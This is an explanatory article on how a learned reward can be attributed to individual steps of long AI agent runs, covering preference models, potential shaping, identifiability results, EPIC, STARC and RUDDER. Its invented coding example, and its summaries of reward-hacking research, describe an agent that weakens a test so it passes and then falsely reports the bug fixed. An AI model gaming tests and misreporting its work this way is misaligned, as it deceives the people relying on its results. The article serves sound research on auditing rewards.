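# Attributing a learned reward to specific steps in long agent runs

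## What does it mean for a learned reward to value a particular step?

A learned reward is a model that scores what an AI agent does. Developers train it on human preferences, labels or demonstrations instead of writing the scoring rule by hand, then use its scores to train agents or to pick the best of several attempts at a task. The model often gives one number for a whole attempt, even one with a hundred separate decisions. Attributing the reward to steps means working out how each decision affected that number. Developers can then check whether the reward favours the behaviour they wanted.

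The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback on its own actions. An agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a web browser or a code repository. A *step* is one decision by the agent together with what the environment returns, such as a command and its output. A *run*, also called an "episode" or "trajectory", is one complete attempt at a task. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. A *reward* is a number for a single step, and the *return* is the total reward of a run. In the standard formulation, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, the agent's goal is a policy that maximizes the expected return.

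A language-model agent's run now usually spans 10 to over 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 or more tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Zhang (2026) in *From Reasoning to Agentic*. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports median runs of about 40 turns for one model and over 70 for a larger one. Runs can be much longer in *ProgramBench* (2026), where agents rebuild whole programs from scratch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 868 commands per task there, and its longest run reached 1,978 turns.

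### From comparisons to a reward

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to give either one a mark. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on this. They showed contractors pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games, and asked which clip they preferred. They then fitted a reward function $\hat r$, which takes an observation $o_t$ and an action $a_t$ and returns a number, so that it predicted the answers:

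$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

The left side is the predicted probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, with each clip's return as its strength. If $\hat R^1$ and $\hat R^2$ are the two returns, the formula reduces to $1/(1+e^{-(\hat R^1-\hat R^2)})$. The probability is 50 percent when the returns are equal, 73 percent when $\hat R^1$ is higher by 1, and 88 percent when it is higher by 2. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for a clear preference is $-\log \hat P$ of the person's choice.

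*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) applies the same formula to whole runs, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still treats it as the standard form.

The formula uses only the difference between the two returns, so adding 5 to both changes no prediction. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes training a reward model as logistic regression on score differences. The raw score is not an absolute measure of quality, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to average zero.

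The sum over steps matters more here. Suppose a person preferred the first of two runs. The derivative of the loss with respect to the reward of a step in that run is $-(1-\hat P)$, and it is the same for every step. One comparison thus pushes the brilliant step, the routine step and the lucky blunder in the winning run upward with equal force, and pushes everything in the losing run down. The model can learn to tell steps apart only because similar steps recur in many runs, some more often among the winners. With clips of a second or two, few steps share each judgement. With a run of a hundred turns, one answer to an either-or question, at most one bit of information, covers them all. (Some ways of moving reward between steps, which theorists call potential shaping, do not even change which policies are best.)

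Many reward models for current agents have no per-step rewards. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) is a benchmark of preferences between complete tool-using runs. A reward model can score each run separately, and the run with the higher score counts as its choice. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model that takes the full transcript of a coding run and predicts YES or NO for whether the agent resolved the issue. Its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. The training labels came from software tests, not human comparisons. Only 12.5 percent of the runs fitted into a window of 32,000 tokens, while 99.5 percent fitted into 128,000. The model gives the whole transcript a single score, which is not a sum of per-step terms that an auditor could separate.

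### What makes a reward wrong

A *misspecified* reward ranks some behaviour differently from how its designers intended. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define it similarly in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, as a proxy that fails to preserve the preference ordering of the true objective. They attribute the problem to compression, because a single score has to represent truthfulness, safety, correctness and much else. Very different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can therefore receive the same score. They list rewriting tests as one form this takes in coding agents.

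A reward can be wrong in this sense and still predict held-out preferences well. In one task that Tien and colleagues studied, a robot brings a spoon to a patient's mouth. The robot approached from the front in nearly all the training runs, so the learned reward depended on the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance, which was what mattered. The learned reward classified 97.6 percent of unseen comparisons correctly. A robot that optimised this reward moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it, and succeeded in about 60 percent of attempts, compared with 99 percent for a robot that optimised the true reward. Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for cases where a learned reward has low error on test comparisons but produces poor behaviour once an agent optimises it.

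### A six-step example

The following run is invented. It is far shorter than a real one, and its purpose is to give every method the same material.

| Step | What the agent does | What the environment returns | A reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the issue: a date function rejects 29 February in leap years | The issue and the relevant code | Right |
| 2 | Reproduces the bug | The error that the issue describes | Right |
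| 3 | Makes a wrong fix: the function now turns 29 February into 28 February | Confirmation of the edit | Wrong |
| 4 | Weakens the test, which demanded 29 February, so that any valid date passes | Confirmation of the edit | Wrong |
| 5 | Runs the tests | All tests pass | Right |
| 6 | Writes a confident summary: the bug is fixed and the tests confirm it | End of the run | Wrong |

The reviewer accepts step 5 because running the tests is sound practice, even though the result no longer proves anything. Step 6 is wrong because the agent had just edited the one test that would have contradicted its summary.

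A learned reward gives this six-step run 0.90, and many different sets of step rewards add up to that total. Each step could get 0.15, or the summary could get 0.90 and the first five steps nothing. The steps could also get 0.3, 0.3, −0.3, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, which penalises the wrong fix and the weakened test. The first split ignores differences between the steps, and the second gives all the credit to the agent's own account of its work. The third looks fairly sensible, except for its reward for the summary. A score of 0.90 also doesn't necessarily mean a 90 percent chance that the work is correct. Shum and colleagues warn of badly calibrated models whose score of 0.9 corresponds to a 60 percent chance.

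In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to score coding runs between 0 and 1, then examined an incorrect run that it passed. The two stretches of transcript with the highest attention weights, a measure of how strongly the network draws on each part of its input, were a list of things the agent believed it had accomplished and a cheerful remark that the fix worked. This suggests that the score rested on the agent's confidence, but other parts of the transcript evidently carried useful information too. When the researchers retrained the verifier without the agent's written thoughts and had it choose among 26 attempts per problem, the share of problems where it picked a correct attempt fell only from 42.8 to 41.4 percent. With only the final code change as input, the share fell to 37.6 percent.

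### Three quantities that share the name "credit"

Researchers use "credit" to mean several quantities, which can differ for the same step. Zhang warns against collapsing them into one unspecified number. Three of them matter for judging a reward.

*Score attribution* measures how much each step of a fixed transcript contributes to the reward model's score for that transcript, without rerunning the agent. In the invented run, an auditor might delete the summary and score the remaining text, then restore the summary and do the same with the test edit. If the score falls sharply without the summary but hardly changes without the test edit, the 0.90 depends on the summary. Raw scores have no natural zero, so an attribution also needs a stated baseline, such as the score of the transcript with the step blanked out.

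*Causal contribution* is how much the expected score would change if the agent had acted differently at a step and the run had gone on from there. In symbols,

$$C_t=\mathbb{E}[\hat R \mid h_t,a_t]-\mathbb{E}[\hat R\mid h_t,a'_t],$$

where $\hat R$ is the learned score of the finished run, $h_t$ is the situation before the step (including the state of the files), $a_t$ is what the agent did and $a'_t$ is the alternative. The expectations average over the ways the run might continue, so a different alternative, or a different policy for the remaining steps, defines a different quantity.

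Step 4 of the invented run, where the agent weakened the test, shows how far a step's contribution to the expected score can be from its attribution. Had the agent left the test alone, step 5 would have revealed a failure. The agent might then have given up and written a subdued summary, which scores badly. In that case, weakening the test raised the expected score substantially, even if the reward model barely responds to the lines that record the edit. But the failure might instead have led the agent to the right fix and an even higher score, in which case step 4's contribution is negative. We can't tell from the transcript alone which would have happened.

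*Step correctness* is a human judgment, not a score, of whether a step was right or wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. A sensible decision that turned out badly, such as a search that found nothing, can therefore still be correct. The annotation rules in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) require an explicit mistake supported by the evidence: a violated instruction, a contradiction of an earlier observation, a misused tool result or an inconsistent claim.

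Annotators often mark only the first mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses this convention in its dataset of agent runs of 20 to 200 steps, where the median position of the first mistake ranged from 2.5 to 14 across groups of tasks. The rationale comes from mathematical reasoning, where later steps inherit the error once a step is false or does not follow. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats the individual correctness of those later steps as ill-defined. The convention fits agents less well. In the invented run, annotators following it would mark the wrong fix at step 3 and never reach the weakened test, which many reviewers would consider the more serious mistake. The table therefore has a separate judgment for each step.

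Human verdicts are also less certain than "right" and "wrong" labels suggest. *TRAJDEBUG* had three annotators identify the decisive error in each run and kept only the runs where at least two of them agreed. Even among those runs, agreement on its longer, more code-heavy part had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.674, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Including the discarded runs would presumably have lowered this figure.

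The term *process reward model* can also cause confusion. It refers to a model that scores each step, while an *outcome reward model* scores the whole run. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the term for models of step correctness and notes that other papers use it for models of eventual success. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the second meaning and defines the quality of a step as the probability of a correct final answer given everything up to and including that step. The two definitions differ when an agent recovers from a mistake. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how a model that continues from a flawed step can repair it and still reach the right answer. A common labelling method, which accepts a step if at least one sampled continuation succeeds, would then label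 the flawed step as correct. A probability of success also describes the state of the run after a step, so measuring what the step itself changed requires comparing that probability with a baseline.

A wrong reward shows up as a disagreement between step correctness and either of the other two quantities. If the confident summary accounts for most of the 0.90, the reward model is rewarding a claim that the reviewer rejects. If weakening the test raises the expected score, training on this reward would encourage the agent to weaken tests again.

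Some disagreements between a step's value and its correctness are harmless. Reading the issue is correct but may receive no value because every run begins that way, and an early mistake that the agent later repairs can belong to a run that deserves its high score. A positive value is suspicious when the step was wrong and nothing later corrected it, as with steps 3, 4 and 6 here. Even then, a single score of 0.90 can't show that the reward is misspecified, because that depends on how it ranks different runs. If an honest run with a correct fix gets 0.97, the reward has ranked those two runs correctly. If a run that leaves the test intact and admits failure gets 0.30, the reward has probably ranked it too low, since most designers would prefer an admitted failure to a disguised one.

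We can't tell from the invented run's score which step the reward values, because the score would be 0.90 whether it came from the summary, the passing tests, the careful reproduction of the bug at step 2, or some mixture of these.

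## Can per-step rewards be recovered from judgements of whole runs?

The 0.90 in the coding example is a single score for a single run. Collecting thousands of other runs and asking people to compare them would help a developer estimate the reward for each step, but even unlimited judgements of complete runs could not determine it uniquely. Many sets of step rewards would fit those judgements equally well, and these sets can assign their highest reward to different steps.

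### Potential shaping

The family comes from a transformation that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Let $R(s,a,s')$ be the reward for a step that starts in state $s$, takes action $a$ and ends in state $s'$. A state is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential. Potential shaping replaces the reward with

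$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 when rewards are not discounted and below 1 when later rewards count for less. Shaping adds a bonus when the agent enters a state with a high potential $\Phi$ and subtracts it when the agent leaves. These terms cancel for every state between the first and the last, so shaping changes the return only by $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the first state and $s_n$ is the state after the last of $n$ steps.

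Suppose an agent in a three-step task with no discounting earns 1 for getting the last step right and nothing otherwise. If the potential is 0 at the start, 1 at the two middle states and 0 at the end, adding the change in potential to each reward gives the first step 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, the second 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and a correct last step 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

| Run | Reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Return |
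|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step right | Original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Last step right | Shaped | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Last step wrong | Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last step wrong | Shaped | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Each complete run has the same return under both rewards, so comparing complete runs cannot distinguish them. But in the successful run, the shaped reward peaks at the first step, while the other peaks at the last. An auditor who read only the shaped version might wrongly conclude that the model rewards agents for starting rather than finishing.

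The three ways of splitting the coding run's 0.90 are related in the same way. The even split of 0.15 per step becomes the split that rewards only the summary if the potential falls by 0.15 at each of the first five steps, to −0.75, and returns to zero at the end. The summary then gets 0.15 + 0.75 = 0.90, and every other step gets zero.

For language-model agents, this freedom is about as wide as it could be. If the reward for a step may depend on the whole transcript so far, the state has to include that transcript, so different histories never lead to the same state. For any two reward functions that agree on the total of every run, we can set the potential at each point to the difference between their cumulative rewards. This potential is zero at the start and end of each run, and shaping with it converts one reward function into the other. Every redistribution that preserves the totals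 is therefore potential shaping. A maze is more restrictive because many paths lead to the same square, and the potential there must be the same for all of them.

### What different kinds of data can settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much of a reward each common kind of training data determines. They treat a data source as a function of the true reward, then find all the changes to the reward that leave the data exactly as they were. A learner can't detect any of those changes, however much data it has. Three of their theorems bear directly on steps:

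| What the learner observes | What it still can't determine |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of complete runs (Theorem 3.7) | Zero-initial potential shaping, and rewards on unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs (Theorem 3.9) | $k$-initial potential shaping, and rewards on unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs (Theorem 3.8) | Only rewards on impossible steps |

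Zero-initial shaping uses a potential that is zero at every starting state. In $k$-initial shaping, the potential has the same value $k$ at every starting state, which shifts every return by the same constant and so doesn't change how returns compare. In both cases, the potential is zero at states where a run ends. A step is unreachable if no run from a permitted start can include it, and impossible if the environment never produces that outcome from that action.

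The proof for complete runs also shows why shaping is the only change to the reward that leaves every complete run's return the same. Suppose two rewards give every complete run the same return, and consider all the ways a run could continue from some state. These runs share everything before that state, so the returns that the two rewards give each continuation must differ by the same amount. That amount depends only on the state, so it is a potential, and it accounts for the whole difference between the two rewards.

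Per-step rewards are easier to recover from comparisons of fragments than from comparisons of whole runs, because a fragment can be a single step. Skalse and colleagues let the learner compare one step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If people prefer the step with probability $p$, its reward is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, up to a scale factor that depends on how noisy their choices are. This comparison distinguishes the two three-step rewards in the table above, since the first step is worth 0 under one and 1 under the other.

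But it is hard to imagine asking a reviewer whether opening a file is better than an empty transcript. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this result relies on very flexible comparisons and leave open what happens when fragments must have a minimum length.

The theorems also assume infinite data, so that the learner knows the exact probability of each answer for every pair of runs, and a correct noise model. In the Bradley–Terry formula, people make more mistakes when two returns are close, so the learner can infer from the error rate how far apart the returns are. From a perfectly consistent judge, it could learn only their order. Suppose three runs have returns of 0, 0.4 and 1. Raising the middle return to 0.6 doesn't change the order, but it changes whether an agent should prefer the middle run to a fifty-fifty gamble between the other two. With finite data and human judges, we should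 expect more ambiguity than the table shows.

Demonstrations also leave the reward partly undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that expert behaviour alone identifies a reward only up to a potential that depends on the state, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result beyond finite sets of states and actions. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) applies Skalse and colleagues' approach to a richer form of comparison. It characterises the rewards that would produce the same answers, then examines what a learner can still guarantee.

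The lecture note gives two remedies, restricting the form of the reward or imposing a normalisation that fixes the potential. For example, a reward model that receives only the current command and its output can't freely move reward between steps according to what happened earlier. Multiple-instance reward models, which learn step rewards from labels on whole runs, rely on such restrictions. The step rewards they produce therefore depend partly on the restriction, so an auditor needs a reason to believe that the restriction holds.

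### When the ambiguity does harm

If the purpose of a learned reward is to find the best policy for the environment it came from, potential shaping does no harm. It changes each policy's expected return by the average potential of the starting states. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so this change is the same for every policy and their ranking stays the same. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses this result by making a learned preference model the potential instead of the reward. Mistakes in the preference model can then affect how quickly the agent learns, but not which policies are optimal.

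This guarantee requires the potential to be zero wherever a run ends. Agent runs often stop because they hit a limit on turns or tokens. If a limit cuts off the three-step task after step 1, the agent has received 1 under the shaped reward and nothing under the original. Two rewards that give every complete run the same total can therefore produce different behaviour when a developer trains on truncated runs.

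Potential shaping is also harmless when there is a change in the environment's dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes. Other gaps in the data are not harmless, because comparisons of complete runs provide no information about steps that were unreachable during training. If the training sandbox prevented agents from deleting tests but the deployed system allows it, the learned reward for deleting a test depends entirely on how the model generalises.

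Theorem 4.2 in Skalse and colleagues' paper concerns a different gap, $S'$-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the expected reward the same. For example, an unreliable test might pass half the time. One reward gives 0 for either result, and another gives +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. Running the test has an expected reward of 0 under both, so an expert who maximises expected return behaves identically. If the test passes 90 percent of the time in deployment, the expected reward for running it becomes 0.8 under the second reward, or 80 if the original figures had been ±100. The theorem generalises this to any change in dynamics. For any expected value you choose, some reward has that value in the new environment and still fits the old data perfectly.

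This result applies to data that depend only on expected values, including demonstrations from experts who act on those values. It doesn't apply to noisy comparisons of complete runs, because people can compare a run where the test passed with one where it failed.

### If people judge decisions instead of outcomes

Theorem 3.8 suggests that fragments are the solution if people judge each fragment by the reward inside it, but Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people often don't. In one of their examples, every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two fragments of two steps each have the same return, −2, but one ends two steps closer to the goal and the other two steps further away. Most people would prefer the fragment that makes progress, while a model based on the return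 inside each fragment predicts that they are equally likely to choose either.

Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to *regret*, the amount by which a clip's decisions fall short of the best available ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ if the agent acts as well as possible from then on, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return if it first takes action $a$ and then acts as well as possible. The *optimal advantage* is

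$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s).$$

An action's advantage is 0 for a best action and negative for anything worse. A clip's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. The probability that someone prefers one clip to another then follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with advantages in place of rewards.

A developer who fits the usual model to such preferences will still get a function that scores each step, but it approximates the optimal advantage. The optimal advantage is a shaped version of the true reward, with $V^*$ as the potential, so optimising the exact advantage leads to the same best policies. However, its high and low values mean something different from the reward's. Suppose the agent in the three-step task makes a mistake at step 1 that rules out success. The original reward is (0, 0, 0), and the only sign of the mistake is the missing reward at the end. The advantages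 are (−1, 0, 0), which places the loss at the step that caused it.

Optimal advantage compares each step with the best available action, so it shows where a loss became irreversible, which is not always where the agent made its mistake. Suppose the designers of the coding agent intend a reward of 1 for a correct fix with the tests intact and an honest summary, and 0 otherwise. After the agent makes the wrong fix at step 3 and weakens the test at step 4, an ideal agent could still undo both and earn the full reward. Those steps therefore have an advantage of 0, and the entire loss falls on step 6, where the agent ends the run and can no longer repair the damage. The reviewer, however, marked all three steps wrong.

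The argument applies more to clips than to complete runs. Knox and colleagues show that regret and return predict the same preferences when outcomes are deterministic and two runs share a starting state and both reach an end. Whole-run judgements then leave the usual ambiguity, because many different step rewards fit them and the advantage is just one of these.

As evidence for the regret model, Knox and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which it assigned a higher likelihood to a dataset of human preferences than the return model did. The experiments in their 2023 paper use synthetic preferences generated from the regret model, so they show what would happen if people judged by regret but don't test whether people do. They also say that regret doesn't describe all human preferences. It seems safest to treat the meaning of a clip-trained reward as an open empirical question for each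 dataset.

Comparing clips of equal length can't reveal a constant that the model adds to every step's reward. If that constant gives some loop of states a positive total reward, an agent that maximises the undiscounted total will never stop. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will hurry to finish. In 1,080 tests in small grid environments, Knox and colleagues compared using the learned advantage as a reward with choosing the action that had the highest advantage. Performance differed in 75 tests, and in 73 of them this bias correctly predicted which approach would do better. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of each run reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Coding agents also decide when to stop, so a per-step reward that is slightly too high everywhere could matter a good deal.

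### Removing the shaping before reading the steps

If shaping makes step rewards hard to read, perhaps an auditor can remove it first. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search all potentials for the one that makes the reward simplest. They represent the potential as a neural network and train it to minimise a loss. One loss favours sparse rewards by penalising the average size of $|r|$ or of $\log(1+|r|)$. Another favours smooth rewards by penalising changes between neighbouring steps. The method only needs to query the learned reward, so it works with any model that scores individual steps.

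In a 10-by-10 grid with a reward at one goal square, Jenner and Gleave disguised the reward with several potentials, including a random one, and the method recovered something close to the original each time. It did less well on rewards learned from synthetic preferences, which remained noisy. Jenner and Gleave take the leftover noise as evidence that the learned rewards contained real errors, since no potential could account for it. This makes the method a useful diagnostic, because irregularities it can't remove are more likely to be errors than those it can.

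The simplest split doesn't always put the reward on the right step, though. For the coding run alone, the even split and the summary-only split have the same total absolute reward, 0.90, so they tie under the $|r|$ cost. The split that penalised the wrong fix and the weakened test has a total of 2.10, so it ranks last under this cost even though it is the most sensible of the three. The even split has the lowest smoothness cost. Adding other runs would constrain the choice, but the answer would still depend on which runs and which cost the auditor chose. Jenner and Gleave recommend showing users the results from several costs. They also warn that shaping can make learning easier or harder, so an agent trained on the original reward may not learn the policy that the simplified version suggests.

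Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, avoid the search by using a formula. Their method, EPIC, converts each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions the user chooses. The formula adds the average reward for leaving $s'$, then subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$ and an overall average. Raising the potential of $s$ lowers the first term and raises the correction by the same amount, so the shaping cancels. EPIC then measures the distance between two rewards as $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their standard forms.

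In the three-step task, with a single action and four equally likely states, this turns both rewards for the successful run into (−0.06, 0.19, 0.69), which peaks at the last step. But the calculation uses a reward for all 16 ordered pairs of states, and only three of those pairs are steps the agent can take, so data from runs can't constrain the other 13. If the second learned reward is 1 for the first step and happens to be 0 for every other pair, its standard form is (0.69, −0.06, −0.06), and the two rewards falsely appear to differ again. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies the same weakness in EPIC, which evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate.

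Poor coverage of states can hide differences between rewards even when every step is possible. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the true one except near a rarely visited state, where it gives a higher reward than for reaching the real goal. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.00005 when measured on runs from an expert, but 0.397 when measured on a mixture of expert and random behaviour. Agents trained on Mirage did badly, so the larger distance was the informative one.

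Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances that remove $S'$-redistribution as well as potential shaping. They prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. One of their standard forms is

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $V^\pi$ is the expected return from a state under some fixed reference policy $\pi$. This expression is the advantage of the action over what $\pi$ would achieve on average. It is thus a form of causal contribution, with the reference policy's typical behaviour as the alternative. Suppose $\pi$ gets the last step of the three-step task right half the time. Both the original and the shaped reward then give (0, 0, 0.5) for the successful run and (0, 0, −0.5) for the failed one. So there is a step-level quantity that whole-run returns can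 determine, but it belongs to a reward, an environment and a reference policy together.

In 49,152 pairs of rewards from small random environments, the distance based on this form had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Regret here is the reward lost by optimising the wrong function. Estimates were less reliable in a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states, where the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was about 0.9, although the true distance was zero. The method still ranked that copy as closer than three rewards that really were different.

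All of these methods need a reward for each step, which a long agent run may not provide. The coding model that Shum and colleagues trained, for example, gives one score to a whole transcript. EPIC and STARC measure the distance between two rewards, so they can detect a wrong reward only by comparing it with a trusted one, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Preprocessing doesn't need a trusted reward, but the auditor has to judge whether the simplified reward looks right.

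The methods also need many observed steps from similar states. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) tested EPIC's standard form on a constant reward of 1 with 1,000 random potentials added, in an environment with eight states. Every version should have produced the same value. The standard deviation was 0 with all transitions available, 2.84 with 33 percent missing and 7.36 with 77 percent missing. The paper's alternative, SRRD, is less affected by missing transitions because it builds its averages from the transitions in the data. But it still averages over the steps recorded from each state, and an agent's transcript usually has only one step per state.

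With a single transcript, removing the shaping reduces every step's reward to zero. The only estimate of the value at any point is the reward still to come in that run. For the even split of the coding run, this is 0.90 before step 1 and 0.75 after it, so STARC's formula gives step 1 a reward of 0.15 − 0.90 + 0.75 = 0. The other five steps also get zero, as does every step under any other split of the 0.90. To get a nonzero result, the auditor has to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently from the same point.

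## How does return decomposition divide a score among steps?

*Return decomposition* uses thousands of other runs by the same agent to establish how such runs usually go, because a single transcript can't show how a run might otherwise have gone. A developer trains a model to predict a run's return from its steps, then uses that model to assign a reward to each step. Researchers developed the technique to speed up training, because an agent learns slowly when its only feedback is one number at the end of a long run. The resulting division of the score can help an agent learn and still mislead an auditor about what the reward favours.

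### RUDDER's prefix differences

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, gave the technique its name. They explain the idea with someone who repairs watches and sells them. The cost of a repair is known at once, while the cost of delivery comes later. If the repairer knows the average delivery cost for a brand, they can add it to the repair cost immediately and judge the job without waiting. RUDDER likewise moves each reward to the moment when it becomes predictable:

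1. Collect finished runs and their returns.
2. Train a sequence model to predict the final return after every step, using only the steps so far. RUDDER uses an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward.
3. Give each step its *prefix difference*, which is the prediction after the step minus the prediction before it.
4. If the last prediction misses the actual return, add the error as an extra reward at the end, so that the total is exact.

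In the invented coding run, the return is the learned score of 0.90. Suppose the sequence model predicts 0.10 before the run starts and then makes these predictions:

| Step | Predicted score after the step | Prefix difference | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the issue | 0.15 | 0.05 | Right |
| 2. Reproduces the bug | 0.20 | 0.05 | Right |
| 3. Makes a wrong fix | 0.20 | 0 | Wrong |
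| 4. Weakens the test | 0.20 | 0 | Wrong |
| 5. Runs the tests | 0.55 | 0.35 | Right |
| 6. Writes a confident summary | 0.90 | 0.35 | Wrong |

The differences add up to 0.80. The remaining 0.10 was the forecast before the agent acted, so it belongs to no step, although a developer who starts the forecast from zero would credit it to step 1. An auditor would rightly be suspicious of the 0.35 credited to the summary, and might also conclude that weakening the test did not affect the reward, because it gets no credit.

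The new rewards give every run the same total as before, a property that Arjona-Medina and colleagues call strict return equivalence. The method is in effect potential shaping, with the forecast as the potential, and the best policies stay the same by Theorem 1 in the RUDDER paper. This guarantee holds however bad the forecasts are, so an auditor can't use it to decide which division to believe.

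Theorem 2 singles out one division. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if the rewards still to come average zero after every step, so that the agent never has to wait to find out what an action was worth. For a given policy $\pi$, this is true exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},s_t,a_t]=q^\pi(s_t,a_t)-q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the redistributed reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The Q-value $q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected original return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The optimal reward for a step is therefore the difference between consecutive Q-values. "Optimal" refers to how easily an agent can learn from the rewards, so even a badly misspecified reward has an optimal redistribution.

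### What the differences measure

Suppose the forecasts are exact. Let $V(h_t)$ be the expected final score given the history $h_t$ before a step, and let $Q(h_t,a_t)$ be the expected final score once the agent has chosen its action but before the environment responds. The prefix difference then has two parts:

$$V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t)=\underbrace{Q(h_t,a_t)-V(h_t)}_{\text{the agent's choice}}+\underbrace{V(h_{t+1})-Q(h_t,a_t)}_{\text{the environment's response}}$$

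The part for the agent's choice is a causal contribution, with the agent's usual behaviour as the alternative. The part for the environment's response is news or luck. If the coding agent always runs the tests after an edit, its choice at step 5 contributes nothing, and the whole 0.35 comes from the result. (RUDDER compares forecasts made just after each action, so it pairs an action with the environment's response to the previous one, but the ingredients are the same.)

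Both parts depend on the agent's policy. Suppose that runs like the coding example end with an average score of 0.90 if the agent weakens the test at step 4 and 0.30 if it leaves the test alone. If the agent weakens the test 10 percent of the time, the forecast before step 4 is 0.36, and weakening the test is credited with 0.54, the difference between 0.90 and the forecast. If the agent weakens it 95 percent of the time, the forecast is 0.87 and the same act is credited with 0.03, even though the reward model and the transcript are identical.

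This can hide the effect of a bad reward from an audit. If training on that reward teaches an agent to weaken tests, the prefix difference for weakening a test shrinks towards zero as the habit forms, even though weakening a test still raises the reward as much as before. To see the effect, an auditor needs forecasts based on an agent without the habit.

The forecasts also come from a second model. The reward model under audit scored only finished runs, and RUDDER's network learned to predict those scores from the agent's typical behaviour. A prefix difference of 0.35 is therefore a change in the network's prediction, not a score the reward model gave the step. Zhang treats such learned value estimates as predictive proxies for causal credit unless researchers have calibrated them against interventions or real continuations. A transcript may also omit facts that affect the outcome, such as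 the contents of a file the agent never opened. Of the 42 credit-assignment papers that Zhang audited in full, only 10 proposed a mechanism for handling such omissions.

### When later steps take the credit

An exact forecast already accounts for any rise that can be predicted. In the coding run, the weakened test was bound to pass at step 5. If the agent always runs the tests next, an exact forecast would have reached 0.55 at step 4, and weakening the test would have received the 0.35 that went to running the tests. The table gives step 4 zero because the forecast was wrong.

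Arjona-Medina and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the *explaining-away problem*. When the only reward comes at the end, the final state must contain everything that determines it. A network can then predict the return from late states alone, without learning which earlier actions produced them. Agent transcripts seem especially prone to this because later text often reports the results of earlier work. A network may be able to predict a score of 0.90 from just "All tests pass" and a confident summary.

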